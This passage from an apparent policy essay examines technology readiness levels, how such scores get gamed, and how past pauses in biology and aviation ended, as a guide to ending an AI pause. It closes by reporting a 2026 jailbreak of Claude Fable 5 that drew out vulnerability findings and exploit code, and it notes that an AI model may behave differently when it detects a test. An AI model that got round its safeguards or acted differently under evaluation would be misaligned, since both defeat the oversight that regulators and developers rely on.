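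Design maturity predicted outcomes better. Katz and colleagues measured it by the share of engineering drawings that were ready for release, and programmes that met GAO's standard had less growth in both cost and schedule. A project can have proven technologies before its engineers have settled how they fit together in the finished product. The US Navy's Constellation frigate programme shows the harm an unsettled design can do. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Navy cut the programme from 20 ships to two in November 2025, after years of design instability.

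In a dissertation with the same title as the 2015 paper, Katz also reports a lack of evidence that the Department of Defense's own maturity guidance affects cost or schedule. The legal minimum of level 6 may be too low to make a difference, or the data may have been too limited to detect one. The evidence for GAO's level 7 therefore does not automatically support level 6.

Kamp and Malalla (2019) studied 48 weapon programmes in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, using 151 annual observations from 2007 to 2017. Their conference slides report that whole-system maturity correlated with schedule growth. However, the study excluded cancelled programmes, which probably included some of the worst failures. Public documents rarely give readiness levels, so Kamp and Malalla estimated each level from the tests a programme had completed.

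### How often programmes start early anyway

GAO's newest count covers a fast weapons-buying route, which should produce a working prototype or begin fielding a system within five years. Of the 40 programmes GAO examined, 18 entered this route with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. GAO defines immature as readiness level 6 or lower, except for satellite technologies, which count as mature at level 6. Some technologies were only at level 3 or 4. Technologies remain immature in seven of the eight programmes that GAO counts as still on the route.

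Another 11 programmes since 2018 started without a list of their critical technologies, so nobody could judge whether those technologies were ready. The US Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 infantry vehicle seven years after the programme joined the fast route, and several turned out to be immature.

The count shows that programmes often ignore GAO's advice, but it is weaker evidence that ignoring it harmed them. GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have been easier to deliver than a new hypersonic missile under any rules.

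### Good technology or good management

All these studies compare projects whose organisations chose when to start them. An organisation with patient managers and steady funding is likely both to test early and to finish on time. Its high readiness levels would then predict success without causing it. In GAO's 1999 study, the managers of the successful products could refuse a technology that was not ready, delay the product or relax its requirements. Managers of the troubled programmes had less freedom to do this, so the study cannot separate the benefit of a high readiness level from the benefit of being allowed to wait.

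Kamp and Malalla cite a 2014 study by Bailey and colleagues, which found that the engineering work underlying a readiness assessment predicted quality and performance, but the assessment did not. If a rule requires a badly run project to produce a score, the project might therefore produce one without doing the engineering work, even if nobody inflates the score on purpose. A rule might still help if it gives engineers the time and money to do the tests, and none of these studies rules that out.

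Cost and delay are also the wrong outcomes to measure when deciding whether to end an AI pause. A developer could finish a misuse filter on time and within budget, and attackers could still get past it. To find out whether readiness levels predict safety, researchers would have to compare the levels of many safeguards at release with the harm that followed. The evidence from spacecraft and weapons gives some reason to think that early, realistic testing reduces surprises, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether level 7 would be safe enough.

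### Why averaging levels misleads

Suppose a system needs three technologies, two at level 9 and one at level 3. Their average is 7, which would pass GAO's gate, but the system will not work if the third technology fails.

The spacecraft study has this weakness because Dubos and colleagues weighted each component's level by its share of the programme's cost, then rounded the average down. If an instrument at level 9 accounted for 80% of the cost and a valve at level 3 for the rest, the spacecraft would average 7.8 and count as level 7. They argue that components with a small share of the cost are either minor or already mature. That is often true, but a cheap valve can still disable a spacecraft. GAO avoids the problem in its 2026 comparison by using the lowest level in each programme.

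Weighting cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that the levels are ordinal (ordered but not evenly spaced). For example, a project with technologies at levels 9 and 3 has a higher average than one with technologies at levels 6 and 5, at 6 against 5.5. But if reaching level 3 takes 10% of a technology's total development effort, level 5 takes 50%, level 6 takes 80% and level 9 takes all of it, the first project averages 55% of the effort and the second 65%, which reverses the ranking.

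NASA's records suggest that the distances between readiness levels vary. *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (Jackson, Ho and colleagues, 2015) uses development costs from recent flight missions and instruments on the Mars Science Laboratory. It describes a scale whose steps are uneven and can differ in size from one technology to another.

This criticism invalidates averages of readiness levels but matters little for a threshold. A rule that every critical technology must reach level 7 uses only the order of the levels, so the distances between them don't affect the result.

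### Difficulty and changes of use

A readiness level does not measure how much work remains. One technology at level 5 might need only a month in a test chamber that is already booked, while another might need a material that nobody has invented. Low levels still predict delay on average, because more steps remain, but delays varied widely among NASA's level 4 programmes, so the average is of little help to the manager of a particular programme.

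GAO describes two methods that fill this gap. The Advancement Degree of Difficulty sets out the work needed to reach the next level, its cost, how long it will take and the chance that it will fail. The Research and Development Degree of Difficulty rates the same problem on a five-step scale from easy to very difficult. Both are useful for planning, but they are forecasts, and the readiness scale was designed to keep out confident guesses, so it makes more sense to report them separately from the score. A safeguard's readiness level would then inform the decision to end a pause, and the difficulty of the next step would help in estimating how long the pause might last.

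A score can also lapse when the use changes, and ISO's rule on downgrading allows for this. GAO calls technologies that have already worked in operation "heritage technologies", and warns that people may put them in a new environment, change their form or make them by a different process. For example, a misuse filter with a good record on short conversations would need a new assessment before a developer relied on it for a model that runs code unsupervised for hours.

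The scale's rules already require this reassessment, so people who quote an old score are mostly at fault. The risk is greatest when the change looks small.

### Integration and the system readiness level

Components that work separately can fail when combined. Comanche's contractor struggled to run several avionics modules at once within size and weight limits. In the programmes that Kamp and Malalla studied, integration problems found in operational tests were a statistically significant predictor of technology maturity. Readiness levels cover some integration problems, because level 7 requires a prototype of the system in real conditions. A gate at level 6 or below leaves more of the integration untested.

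One proposed remedy is a second scale, the integration readiness level, which scores each connection between two components. The system readiness level then combines both sets of scores into one number. In a common version, an analyst divides every score by 9, so that the maximum is 1. For two components with technology scores *a* and *b*, joined by a connection with score *r*, the calculation goes as follows:

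- The first component's score is (a + r × b) / 2.
- The second component's score is (r × a + b) / 2.
- The system's score is the average of these, which simplifies to (1 + r) × (a + b) / 4.

If both components have flown successfully and are at level 9, but the connection between them is only at level 4, the system scores (1 + 4/9) × 2 / 4, or 0.72. A system with both components and the connection at level 7 scores (1 + 7/9) × (14/9) / 4, or 0.69. The formula ranks the first system higher, although it was meant to expose poorly tested connections.

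Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer, criticised the index for doing arithmetic on ordinal scores. The same objection applies to averages, but multiplication makes the problem worse because strong components can hide a weak connection as well as a weak component. The integration scale is still useful. An assessor could report the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level side by side, and a gate could set a minimum for each.

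For an AI model, one connection might be between a misuse filter and the staff who respond to its alerts. The filter and the staff could each pass their own tests even if the alerts went to an inbox that nobody checks at weekends.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

Mature technology did not keep NASA's James Webb Space Telescope on budget. By April 2007, reviewers from outside the project had accepted all ten of its critical technologies as mature, at level 6. NASA formally committed to building the telescope more than a year later, and planned to launch it in 2014 at a total cost of about $5 billion. It launched in December 2021, after the cost had risen to almost $10 billion.

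In 2010, an independent panel led by John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory praised the project's technical work and blamed the overruns on budgeting and management. The budget NASA had approved in 2008 left out costs that project staff already knew they might face, and held too little in reserve. When problems appeared, managers postponed work to later years, which made it more expensive. The panel estimated that the telescope would cost at least $6.5 billion and could launch no earlier than September 2015.

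Even that proved optimistic, so the causes identified in the 2010 review cannot account for the whole overrun. In 2018 another independent board found that mistakes in assembly and testing had caused further delay. Technicians had damaged valves in the propulsion system by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and fasteners had come loose from the cover of the telescope's sunshield during a test. An assessment of ten separate technologies would not have caught either mistake.

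Yet the technologies worked once the telescope reached space. Webb is strong evidence against using readiness levels to forecast cost and schedule, but hardly any evidence against the narrower use of recording what engineers have shown to work. An AI developer with a well-tested filter could fail in the same way if it budgeted for too few people to investigate what the filter flagged, or if an engineer switched the filter off by mistake during an update.

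## How readiness scores have been gamed

The people who produce readiness scores often benefit from high ones. GAO calls optimism pervasive in government programmes and links it to money. A programme manager may accept an immature technology because its promised performance secures funding. A contractor's manager may overrate a technology, especially just before the government awards a contract. Other managers assume lessons from past programmes will help with theirs, so they look less closely at the evidence.

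People may have reasons to inflate a score, but that doesn't show that any particular score is wrong. One remedy for inflated scores is to make competitors demonstrate their technology early. In October 2018 the US Navy hired two companies to build and test prototypes of a jamming pod for aircraft, before it had decided how to buy the pod. An independent Navy team then checked the companies' assessments of their own designs and confirmed that the technology was available.

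### Gaming, optimism and error

Suppose a programme claims level 6 for a sensor that deserves a 5. This is an error if the assessors misread a test report, and honest optimism if they expected the sensor to pass tests it had not yet undergone. It is gaming if the manager picked an undemanding test because it would produce a 6.

Some disagreement about readiness scores is unavoidable. In a 2016 draft of its guide, GAO observed that scientists, systems engineers and programme managers see readiness differently, which can make scores "variable and subjective". New evidence can also overturn a reasonable score. A US weather satellite programme began development with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature, and further testing by the contractor showed that one technology was less mature than believed. The earlier score looks like an error rather than gaming, since a contractor trying to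 protect a score would have had little reason to run more tests.

Independent rescoring can help distinguish gaming from ordinary error and optimism. If the mistakes are ordinary errors, reviewers should raise about as many scores as they lower. If the original assessors were optimistic, reviewers will lower most of the scores they change, whatever level the gate requires. If the assessors gamed the scores, the inflated ones should sit exactly at the required level and appear shortly before the decision. A cluster of scores at that level proves little without rescoring, because engineers may honestly work until they reach it and then stop.

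The most direct evidence of gaming would be a document showing that a manager dropped a harder test for fear of failing it, but outsiders seldom see such documents. GAO's reports on the programmes described below record choices that raised scores or kept low scores from having consequences, though they mostly do not establish the motive.

### Leaving a technology off the list

When passing a gate depends on the least mature critical technology, managers have a reason to shorten the list of critical technologies. If five technologies are at level 7 and one is at level 4, removing the level 4 technology turns a clear failure into a pass without anyone having to falsify a score.

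In 2015 the US Navy assessed the technologies for its Columbia-class program, a $126 billion plan for 12 submarines that carry nuclear missiles. GAO found that the Navy had not listed several technologies as critical and had therefore understated the technical risk. Congress may not have had full information as it committed more money. GAO uses the case to illustrate the effect of a narrow definition of "critical", so it does not show that the Navy shortened the list in order to pass.

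Lists of the technologies being scored also shrink over time. The US Army's cancelled Future Combat Systems programme divided its technologies into 54 items. By 2005 it had stopped tracking five of them, although the Army or another service was still developing them, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). By 2007 the list was down to 44. However, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reports that some of the items the Army had recently removed were close to full maturity, so dropping them made the programme's scores look worse rather than better.

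A technology should leave the list of critical technologies if it leaves the product. The US Navy removed an armour system from its new aircraft carrier's list when it moved the system to later ships. It is more worrying when people stop scoring a technology that the product still needs. GAO asks for written reasons for each exclusion and suggests letting the independent team draw up its own list. The team can also keep a list of "watch items", which are not critical now but could become so if the design changes. For an AI model, the staff who respond to a misuse filter's alerts might belong on such a list.

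### Choosing an easy environment

Because a relevant environment may leave out some conditions of real use, a programme can raise a score to level 5 or 6 by arguing that the hardest condition is not relevant.

The Army rated a lightweight 120-millimetre cannon for Future Combat Systems at technology readiness level 6 after firing it from a fixed stand. It planned to fire the gun from a turret in 2007 and from a vehicle in 2009. But the Army wanted a light gun because it wanted a light vehicle, and GAO pointed out that it was not yet certain that the turret and vehicle would withstand the blast. The rating was defensible for the gun alone, because the gun had met its baseline requirements.

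The programme's radio network had a similar problem with scale. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) reports that tests had used only 30 nodes (radios or other connected devices), while a brigade might need as many as 5,000. Such networks perform worse as nodes join, so a small test gives little idea of how a full network would cope with the traffic.

The main countermeasure was independent review, which caught some doubtful ratings. In 2007 reviewers lowered the Army's score for the guidance system of a new munition, and in 2008 they questioned the evidence for level 6 on three network technologies. These checks came four or five years after the programme passed its gate, too late to prevent the early start. Setting the test conditions before anyone sees a result would address the problem sooner, but it would not help with an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

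### Borrowing credit from an older use

In 2007 the Army rated only two of the 44 critical technologies in Future Combat Systems at level 7, and both ratings were based largely on work with other systems. One was a system for monitoring soldiers' health and treating casualties, which the Army was already installing in its Stryker armoured vehicles. The other was the Excalibur guided artillery shell, which existing howitzers fired. GAO noted that the new programme's vehicles did not yet exist, and that the Army had reported a risk that the shell would not be fully compatible with the new cannon.

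A score can also come from a design that the project has abandoned. The Army rated its active protection system, which was meant to shoot down incoming rockets and shells, at level 6 based on one design and then chose another. The Army itself lowered the rating to 5 in the next assessment, which suggests that the earlier score was premature but not that anyone was hiding something.

By early 2009, a first version of the armour had passed what the Army considered a level 6 demonstration, but the Army intended to use that version only on prototypes. The first production vehicles were to have a later, lighter version, which was due to reach level 6 in 2012. Anyone who read in 2009 that the armour was at level 6 could easily have thought that the score applied to the armour that would protect soldiers in combat.

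GAO's remedy is to make assessors record what the older technology was for and how its design has changed since. This works only if someone then asks whether the differences matter. The Army's experience with its Crusader artillery system suggests that the people who know the old version best may be the least inclined to ask.

### Scoring the parts and ignoring the system

Accurate scores for separate technologies can hide weaknesses in the whole system. Future Combat Systems was especially exposed to this because its light vehicles relied on several layers of defence. The network was supposed to let soldiers find the enemy first. If the enemy fired anyway, active protection would destroy the incoming weapon, and armour would stop whatever got through.

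GAO asked what would happen if the network, the active protection and the armour each underperformed by 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, so that eight out of 1,000 get through. If each layer instead stops 72%, which is 10% less, 22 get through. Each layer's shortfall would look modest on its own, but the number of successful attacks would nearly triple. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that relies on a misuse filter, account checks and human reviewers, each with its own passing score.

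Congress tried to deal with this by requiring the Department of Defense to determine, for a 2009 review of the programme, whether actual demonstrations, and not just simulations, had shown that the concept would work. The department's acquisition board then wrote its own criteria, which called for delivering early prototypes, demonstrating selected capabilities and completing events such as a joint experiment in 2008. GAO found that none of these criteria addressed whether the concept as a whole worked.

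A programme can complete an experiment whatever the result, so a criterion that requires only completion measures activity. The board may have had little choice, because the network and the vehicles were not ready for a full demonstration. But in that case the honest answer to Congress's question was "not yet", and the criteria let the Army pass without saying so.

### Future Combat Systems

The Army wanted to replace its heavy armoured vehicles with lighter ones that aircraft could deliver quickly to a war. It first planned 18 systems and later cut the number to 14. The programme had to pass a gate in May 2003 to enter full development.

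The scoring for that gate was good. Army technologists assessed 31 critical technology areas, and GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2003) praised the process as transparent and clear about the technical challenges. Seven areas were at level 6 or already had a funded development programme. Ten were between levels 5 and 6, ten were at level 5, and four were lower. An independent assessment confirmed the scores.

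The independent assessment also concluded that the scores supported going ahead, and on 17 May the Department of Defense approved the programme. The department attached 14 tasks to the approval and ordered another full review for November 2004. If some technologies failed to mature, the Army planned to change the requirements and pursue those technologies in a later phase.

The programme passed with 24 of its 31 technology areas below level 6 because the department accepted a plan to mature the technologies in place of evidence that they were mature. Strictly speaking, this gamed the gate rather than the score, since nobody had to inflate a score.

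In 2003 the Army expected every critical technology to reach level 6 by 2006, but the plan soon fell behind schedule. The table shows the Army's ratings as GAO later reported them, with the technologies divided more finely than in the original 31 areas.

| Date | Level 7 or higher | Level 6 | Level 5 or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of development, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| April 2005 | 0 | 18 | 31 | 49 |
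| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 |

The last row probably overstates the programme's readiness. Independent reviewers had not yet confirmed the rating for 13 of the technologies that the Army put at level 6 in January 2009. If they had rejected all 13, the share at level 6 or above would have fallen from 91% to 61%.

The number of technologies counted as mature also depended on which level was the threshold. The Department of Defense preferred level 7 but accepted level 6. In 2007, 32 of the 44 technologies had reached at least level 6, but only two had reached level 7. Army engineers stopped tracking a technology once it reached level 6, because they regarded the remaining work as "system integration". GAO disagreed. Integration often means adapting a technology to the space, weight and power available in a real vehicle,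 which is largely what level 7 requires, so the Army was leaving unfinished level 7 work out of its count.

Congress responded by requiring the 2009 review to determine whether every critical technology had reached at least level 6. This prevented the Army from going any lower, but it also gave the weaker of the two standards legal standing. Lowering a standard for everyone is different from granting a waiver, which leaves the standard in place and records an exception.

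The Army also narrowed what its active protection system had to do. Early requirements included defeating long-range weapons such as antitank missiles, but the Army put off demonstrating that ability until 2011 or 2012. It tested a short-range version in late 2008 and declared that the system had reached level 6. The review was due in 2009, so the timing could point to gaming, but it is not proof, because engineers often have good reasons to solve the easier half of a problem first.

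Meanwhile, the vehicles had become too heavy for the C-130 transport aircraft that was supposed to carry them. The programme's software estimate grew from about 32 million lines of code to 95 million, partly because the newest figure included operating systems that earlier ones had left out. A small robot meant to run for six hours between battery changes ran for 5.4 hours at most.

By 2006 the programme's total estimated cost had reached $160.7 billion, 76% more than at the start, partly because a restructuring had enlarged the programme and added four years. The Army expected to have spent $18 billion by 2009, and the programme ended two years later without producing the promised force.

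GAO's reports are more consistent with Army leaders openly taking a risk than with deception. GAO notes that the leaders deliberately started the programme early to change the Army's culture, and that they believed the risks were manageable. It also attributes the slow progress to the unpredictability of developing new technology, which is why it wants that work finished before a programme begins. The low scores of 2003 were an accurate warning, but the people who could have acted on it chose to go ahead.

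### The Ford-class carrier

The US Navy first planned to introduce the new technologies for its next aircraft carriers gradually, over three ships. In 2002 the Department of Defense decided to put them on the first ship of a new class, the USS Gerald R. Ford. The programme passed its development gate in 2004, and shipbuilders began making parts of the hull the next year.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) counted 16 critical technologies, including an electromagnetic system to launch aircraft in place of steam catapults and new arresting gear to stop them as they land. The ship would also have elevators that used magnetic fields instead of cables to lift bombs and missiles to the flight deck. Three years after the gate, the launch system, the arresting gear and a new radar were all behind schedule and faced demanding tests, with little time to fix any problems the tests revealed. In a later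 review of the ship's history, GAO concluded that construction had begun with immature technologies and an unrealistic business case.

The Navy signed the main construction contract in September 2008. Installing equipment is cheapest while a ship is still in separate blocks, before doors and other machinery restrict access. To meet the installation dates, the Navy had some systems built before tests had shown they were mature, according to GAO's *Ford-Class Carriers* (2013).

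This made it very hard to go back on the promise to mature the technology later. Once workers are building a hull around a particular catapult, the Navy must respond to a bad test result by either repairing the catapult at almost any price or redesigning the ship. A low readiness score would still be accurate at that stage, but it would come too late to keep the technology off the ship.

In 2006 Congress capped the purchase cost of the first Ford-class aircraft carrier at $10.5 billion, with allowances for inflation and other factors. By 2013 the expected cost was $12.8 billion. The Maritime Executive's *The Third Ford-Class Carrier Will Be Delayed for Years* (2025) puts the final increase in construction cost at $2.8 billion. It also reports that the ship was due in 2015, entered service in 2017 and was incomplete when the Navy received it.

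The problems continued at sea. In 2018 the Pentagon's testing office found that the carrier's launch system, arresting gear, elevators and radar had poor or unknown reliability, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. GAO later found that none of the elevators between the main deck and the lower decks worked, the military news site Task & Purpose reported. The Japan Times' *U.S. Navy's priciest carrier ever struggles to get jets off deck* (2021) reported that the launch and landing systems still broke down too often more than three years after the ship was delivered.

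The Navy had all 11 elevators in place by December 2021. In 2022 the defence publication Janes reported GAO's finding that the ship's 12 critical technologies were mature, although the programme office admitted that it still had trouble demonstrating their reliability. A mature technology can still be unreliable, because a readiness level is a poor guide to how often something breaks. A catapult that works on 99.5% of launches would have about a 55% chance of failing at least once in a day of 160 launches. For the same reason, an AI safeguard that handles millions of requests would need a separate reliability target.

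The USS Gerald R. Ford is weak evidence that anyone inflated a readiness score, because the reports describe schedule pressure and optimistic cost estimates but don't identify a false readiness level. It is much better evidence of what happens when a programme commits itself before its tests are finished. The early commitment mainly led to higher costs, years of delay and a ship that at first could not do everything it was built to do. The technologies eventually proved usable, since the ship had completed its first full deployment by June 2025.

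### Readiness levels in European research grants

Civilian researchers also have reasons to report whichever readiness level suits them. Many calls for proposals under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and its successor, Horizon Europe, state the level at which a project should start or finish. Applicants report their own technology's level, and reviewers usually have only the proposal to judge it by. The European Innovation Council, which funds new technology, also divides its main schemes roughly by maturity, so the level a team reports can affect which grants it may apply for.

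The Horizon 2020 rules defined each technology readiness level in about one line. Level 5, for example, was "technology validated in relevant environment", with a note on industrial settings for some technologies. In *From NASA to EU* (2017), Mihály Héder traced the scale's path into European policy and argued that it had become less concrete and less sophisticated as it spread beyond space programmes. A laboratory that develops a medical test or a farming robot may have no agreed way to decide what counts as a relevant environment.

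The incentives can also push scores down. If a funding call asks for projects that start at level 5, a team at level 3 has a reason to round up. A team at level 7 has a reason to round down, because it might otherwise seem not to need a research grant. Inflated and deflated scores could then cancel out, and a reviewer who looked only at the average would mistake gaming for ordinary error.

Héder's argument and the funding rules show that applicants are under pressure and that the standard is vague, but they do not show that applicants misstate their levels. To check, the European Commission could have specialists rescore a sample of proposals without knowing which level each call required. If the applicants' scores were consistently closer to the required level than the specialists' scores, that would be good evidence of gaming, though some applicants might have read a one-line definition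 generously and in good faith.

### The methods that need no dishonesty

The methods in the cases above are harder to rule out than forged test results because people can also use them honestly. None of the cases depends on forgery, which is easy to forbid and gives an auditor who finds it a clear case.

Leaving out a technology, choosing an easy test environment and counting earlier results towards a current score all involve technical judgement. A manager can misuse that judgement, but a careful engineer can sincerely make the same choices. Rules can help by requiring people to record which technologies they will assess, the test conditions and their reasons before they see the results. A later reviewer can then dispute specific choices.

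Lowering the required level and accepting a promise are even harder to forbid, because the people who do so usually have the authority and can use accurate scores. There are also good reasons to allow both. A required level may turn out to be stricter than the risk justifies or, as with some space hardware, impractical to test for. Engineers also often have to score the parts separately, because they cannot test a complete system before they have built it.

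Suppose the filter on the water-utility model stops 97 of 100 attacks when the agreed standard is 99. The developer publishes the result and asks to release the model now, promising to reach 99 within three months. The promise may be sincere, but by then customers will have built products on the model, and withdrawing it will cost far more than waiting would have. If the filter is still at 97, the developer will probably ask for more time.

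A deadline for another review does not solve this if missing the target has no fixed consequence. The 2003 approval of Future Combat Systems came with 14 tasks and a date for a second full review. Four years later, 12 of its 44 critical technologies were still below level 6, and the Army was preparing to start production.

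## How earlier pauses were ended

Unlike a gate in a weapons programme, a pause stops work already under way, so the people doing that work want to resume it. Earlier pauses in biology, aviation and AI mostly ended when people adopted new rules, approved a list of repairs or reached an agreement. Hardly any ended because a measurement passed a threshold set in advance.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

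In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. There was no evidence that this would happen, but nobody could rule it out.

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, into bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA molecules from spreading. The letter gave no figure for either condition.

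Mostly, the researchers themselves judged whether that condition held. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, provided containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines and issued them in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter.

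The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility, and three levels of bacterial host. The middle level of host required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep a piece of inserted DNA going under test conditions meant to represent the natural environment. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred a strain that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and NIH later certified it at that level. This is close to a readiness test, with a threshold, a simulated environment and a certifier, but it determined which experiments a laboratory could do after the pause and played no part in ending it.

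After the scientists' pause ended, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in July 1976. A board of local residents questioned scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. The residents had no research of their own at stake, so they were arguably more independent judges than the scientists at Asilomar.

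NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research at the end of the 1970s, as experiments suggested the hazards were smaller than feared, and within a few years it had exempted most of the work. Asilomar, which is often cited as a model for AI, is good evidence that researchers will pause if respected colleagues ask them to. It is weaker evidence that matching containment to risk keeps people safe, because the organisms turned out to be mostly harmless, so the rules would have looked successful even if the containment had leaked.

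### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 and since 2025

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, sometimes to find out which natural mutations would be dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories that summer, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

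The government said the pause would last until it had adopted a new policy, following a review by a federal advisory board and the National Academies. This was an administrative condition, so officials could end the pause without showing that any laboratory had become safer, and the pause could also continue for years while laboratories improved. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had initially applied to 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted 10 of them.

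The advisory board reported in May 2016. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a review procedure, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began. The procedure required a department panel to review risky proposals before NIH could fund them. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. None of the criteria had a numerical threshold. NIH is part of the department, so the department was reviewing proposals that its own agency wanted to fund.

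Critics never fully accepted the procedure. The panel worked in private and reviewed only a handful of projects. In January 2023 GAO found that the department had not explained when a scientist should "reasonably" anticipate that an experiment would produce a more dangerous virus, although that standard determined which proposals reached the panel. The small number of reviews may mean that hardly any projects are dangerous, or that researchers are judging their own work leniently.

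The White House wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The new pause covers more kinds of pathogen than the old one but has the same kind of exit condition, since it lasts at least until the White House science office completes a new policy. The order set a 120-day deadline, which passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. The research could not restart then, because the order ties the end of the suspension to the policy and not to the deadline. Meanwhile NIH had asked grant holders to review their own projects and report any that fitted the definition.

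A pause that ends with the adoption of a procedure can return when people stop trusting that procedure. This happened in 2025, and nobody had to show that laboratories had become more dangerous since 2017. Despite this weakness, the approach suits a field in which each experiment carries a different risk, and it is hard to see what single measurement could have replaced the procedure.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

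Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after several other countries had done so.

The FAA's order contained no list of repairs. It kept the aircraft on the ground pending further investigation, and the exit condition took shape as engineers learned what was wrong. When the FAA ended the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months later, it required airlines to do the following for each aircraft:

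- Install new flight-control software, which compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once per event and leaves the pilots able to overpower it.
- Install display software that warns the crew when the sensors disagree.
- Adopt rewritten emergency procedures.
- Move certain wires farther apart.
- Test the sensors, then make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. An inspector can check every item on an individual aircraft, whereas not all of the conditions in biology can be checked this way. The FAA still had to judge whether the new software was good enough, but it based that judgement on test flights and simulations. It also let the public comment on the proposed list before making it final.

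The FAA did not fix its list of requirements at the start of the 737 MAX grounding, so it could act on problems found later. In June 2019 its pilots found in a simulator that the failure of a computer chip could also push the nose down, and that recovering might take too long. Boeing then changed the design so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other. But with the list still open, nobody could say when the grounding would end. Boeing kept setting target dates, and in December 2019 the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing's chief executive that they were unrealistic. Boeing stopped building the aircraft the next month.

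The FAA had approved the original design, partly through Boeing staff acting on its behalf, so it was not an ideal judge of the fix. It brought in experts from NASA and the US Air Force to review the fix, and Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators helped evaluate the training. Because foreign regulators also made their own decisions, a mistaken FAA approval would not have put every MAX back in the air at once. The European Union cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not fly it commercially again until January 2023.

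The repaired system did not cause another crash in the following years. But on 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX 9 over Oregon, because factory workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them, and approved the inspection method within three weeks. The 2020 list dealt with a design fault, so even more careful work on MCAS would not have caught the missing bolts.

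### The cap on 737 production

On 24 January 2024 the FAA barred Boeing from raising production of the MAX above 38 aircraft a month, but let production continue up to that rate. Of all these cases, this one is closest to the manufacturing readiness scale, because the issue was whether a factory could consistently build sound aircraft.

The FAA first said only that it would have to be satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. In February it gave the company 90 days to produce a plan, and the plan that Boeing delivered in May 2024 included six measures for the two sides to track:

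- the share of workers who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting defective work from suppliers
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the assembly line
- quality faults found before delivery

These measures count faults in the process, which appear long before a crash would. They are also harder to game together than separately. If inspectors started to overlook defects, for example, rework hours would fall, but more faults should turn up just before delivery. One weakness is that Boeing supplied the figures, although the FAA had put more of its own inspectors on the factory floor and could compare their findings with Boeing's reports.

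Boeing's published summary named the measures but not the passing values, so an outsider could not have worked out when the cap should rise, or whether the FAA had become more lenient as Boeing's finances got worse. The FAA raised the cap to 42 a month on 17 October 2025, almost 21 months after setting it, and said that its inspectors had first reviewed the production lines extensively.

For much of that time the cap had little effect. Boeing built far fewer than 38 aircraft a month for most of 2024, partly because it had slowed the line and partly because of a strike that lasted more than seven weeks. It reached 38 only around the middle of 2025, then held that rate for several months. The FAA could therefore examine aircraft built at the old limit before deciding to raise it, and it allowed an increase of only about a tenth. A pilot line also provides output to examine before production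 increases.

An AI developer could likewise track several measures and use them to check one another, but it would have more trouble getting comparable evidence. Boeing's next 737 is nearly identical to its last one, whereas a developer's next model may have abilities that its filters have never handled.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Three days later the US government issued an order that took both offline worldwide.

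The trouble began when researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had drawn harmful answers from Fable 5 within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps in a row. These results may also have concerned officials, but it is not clear whether they influenced the decision.

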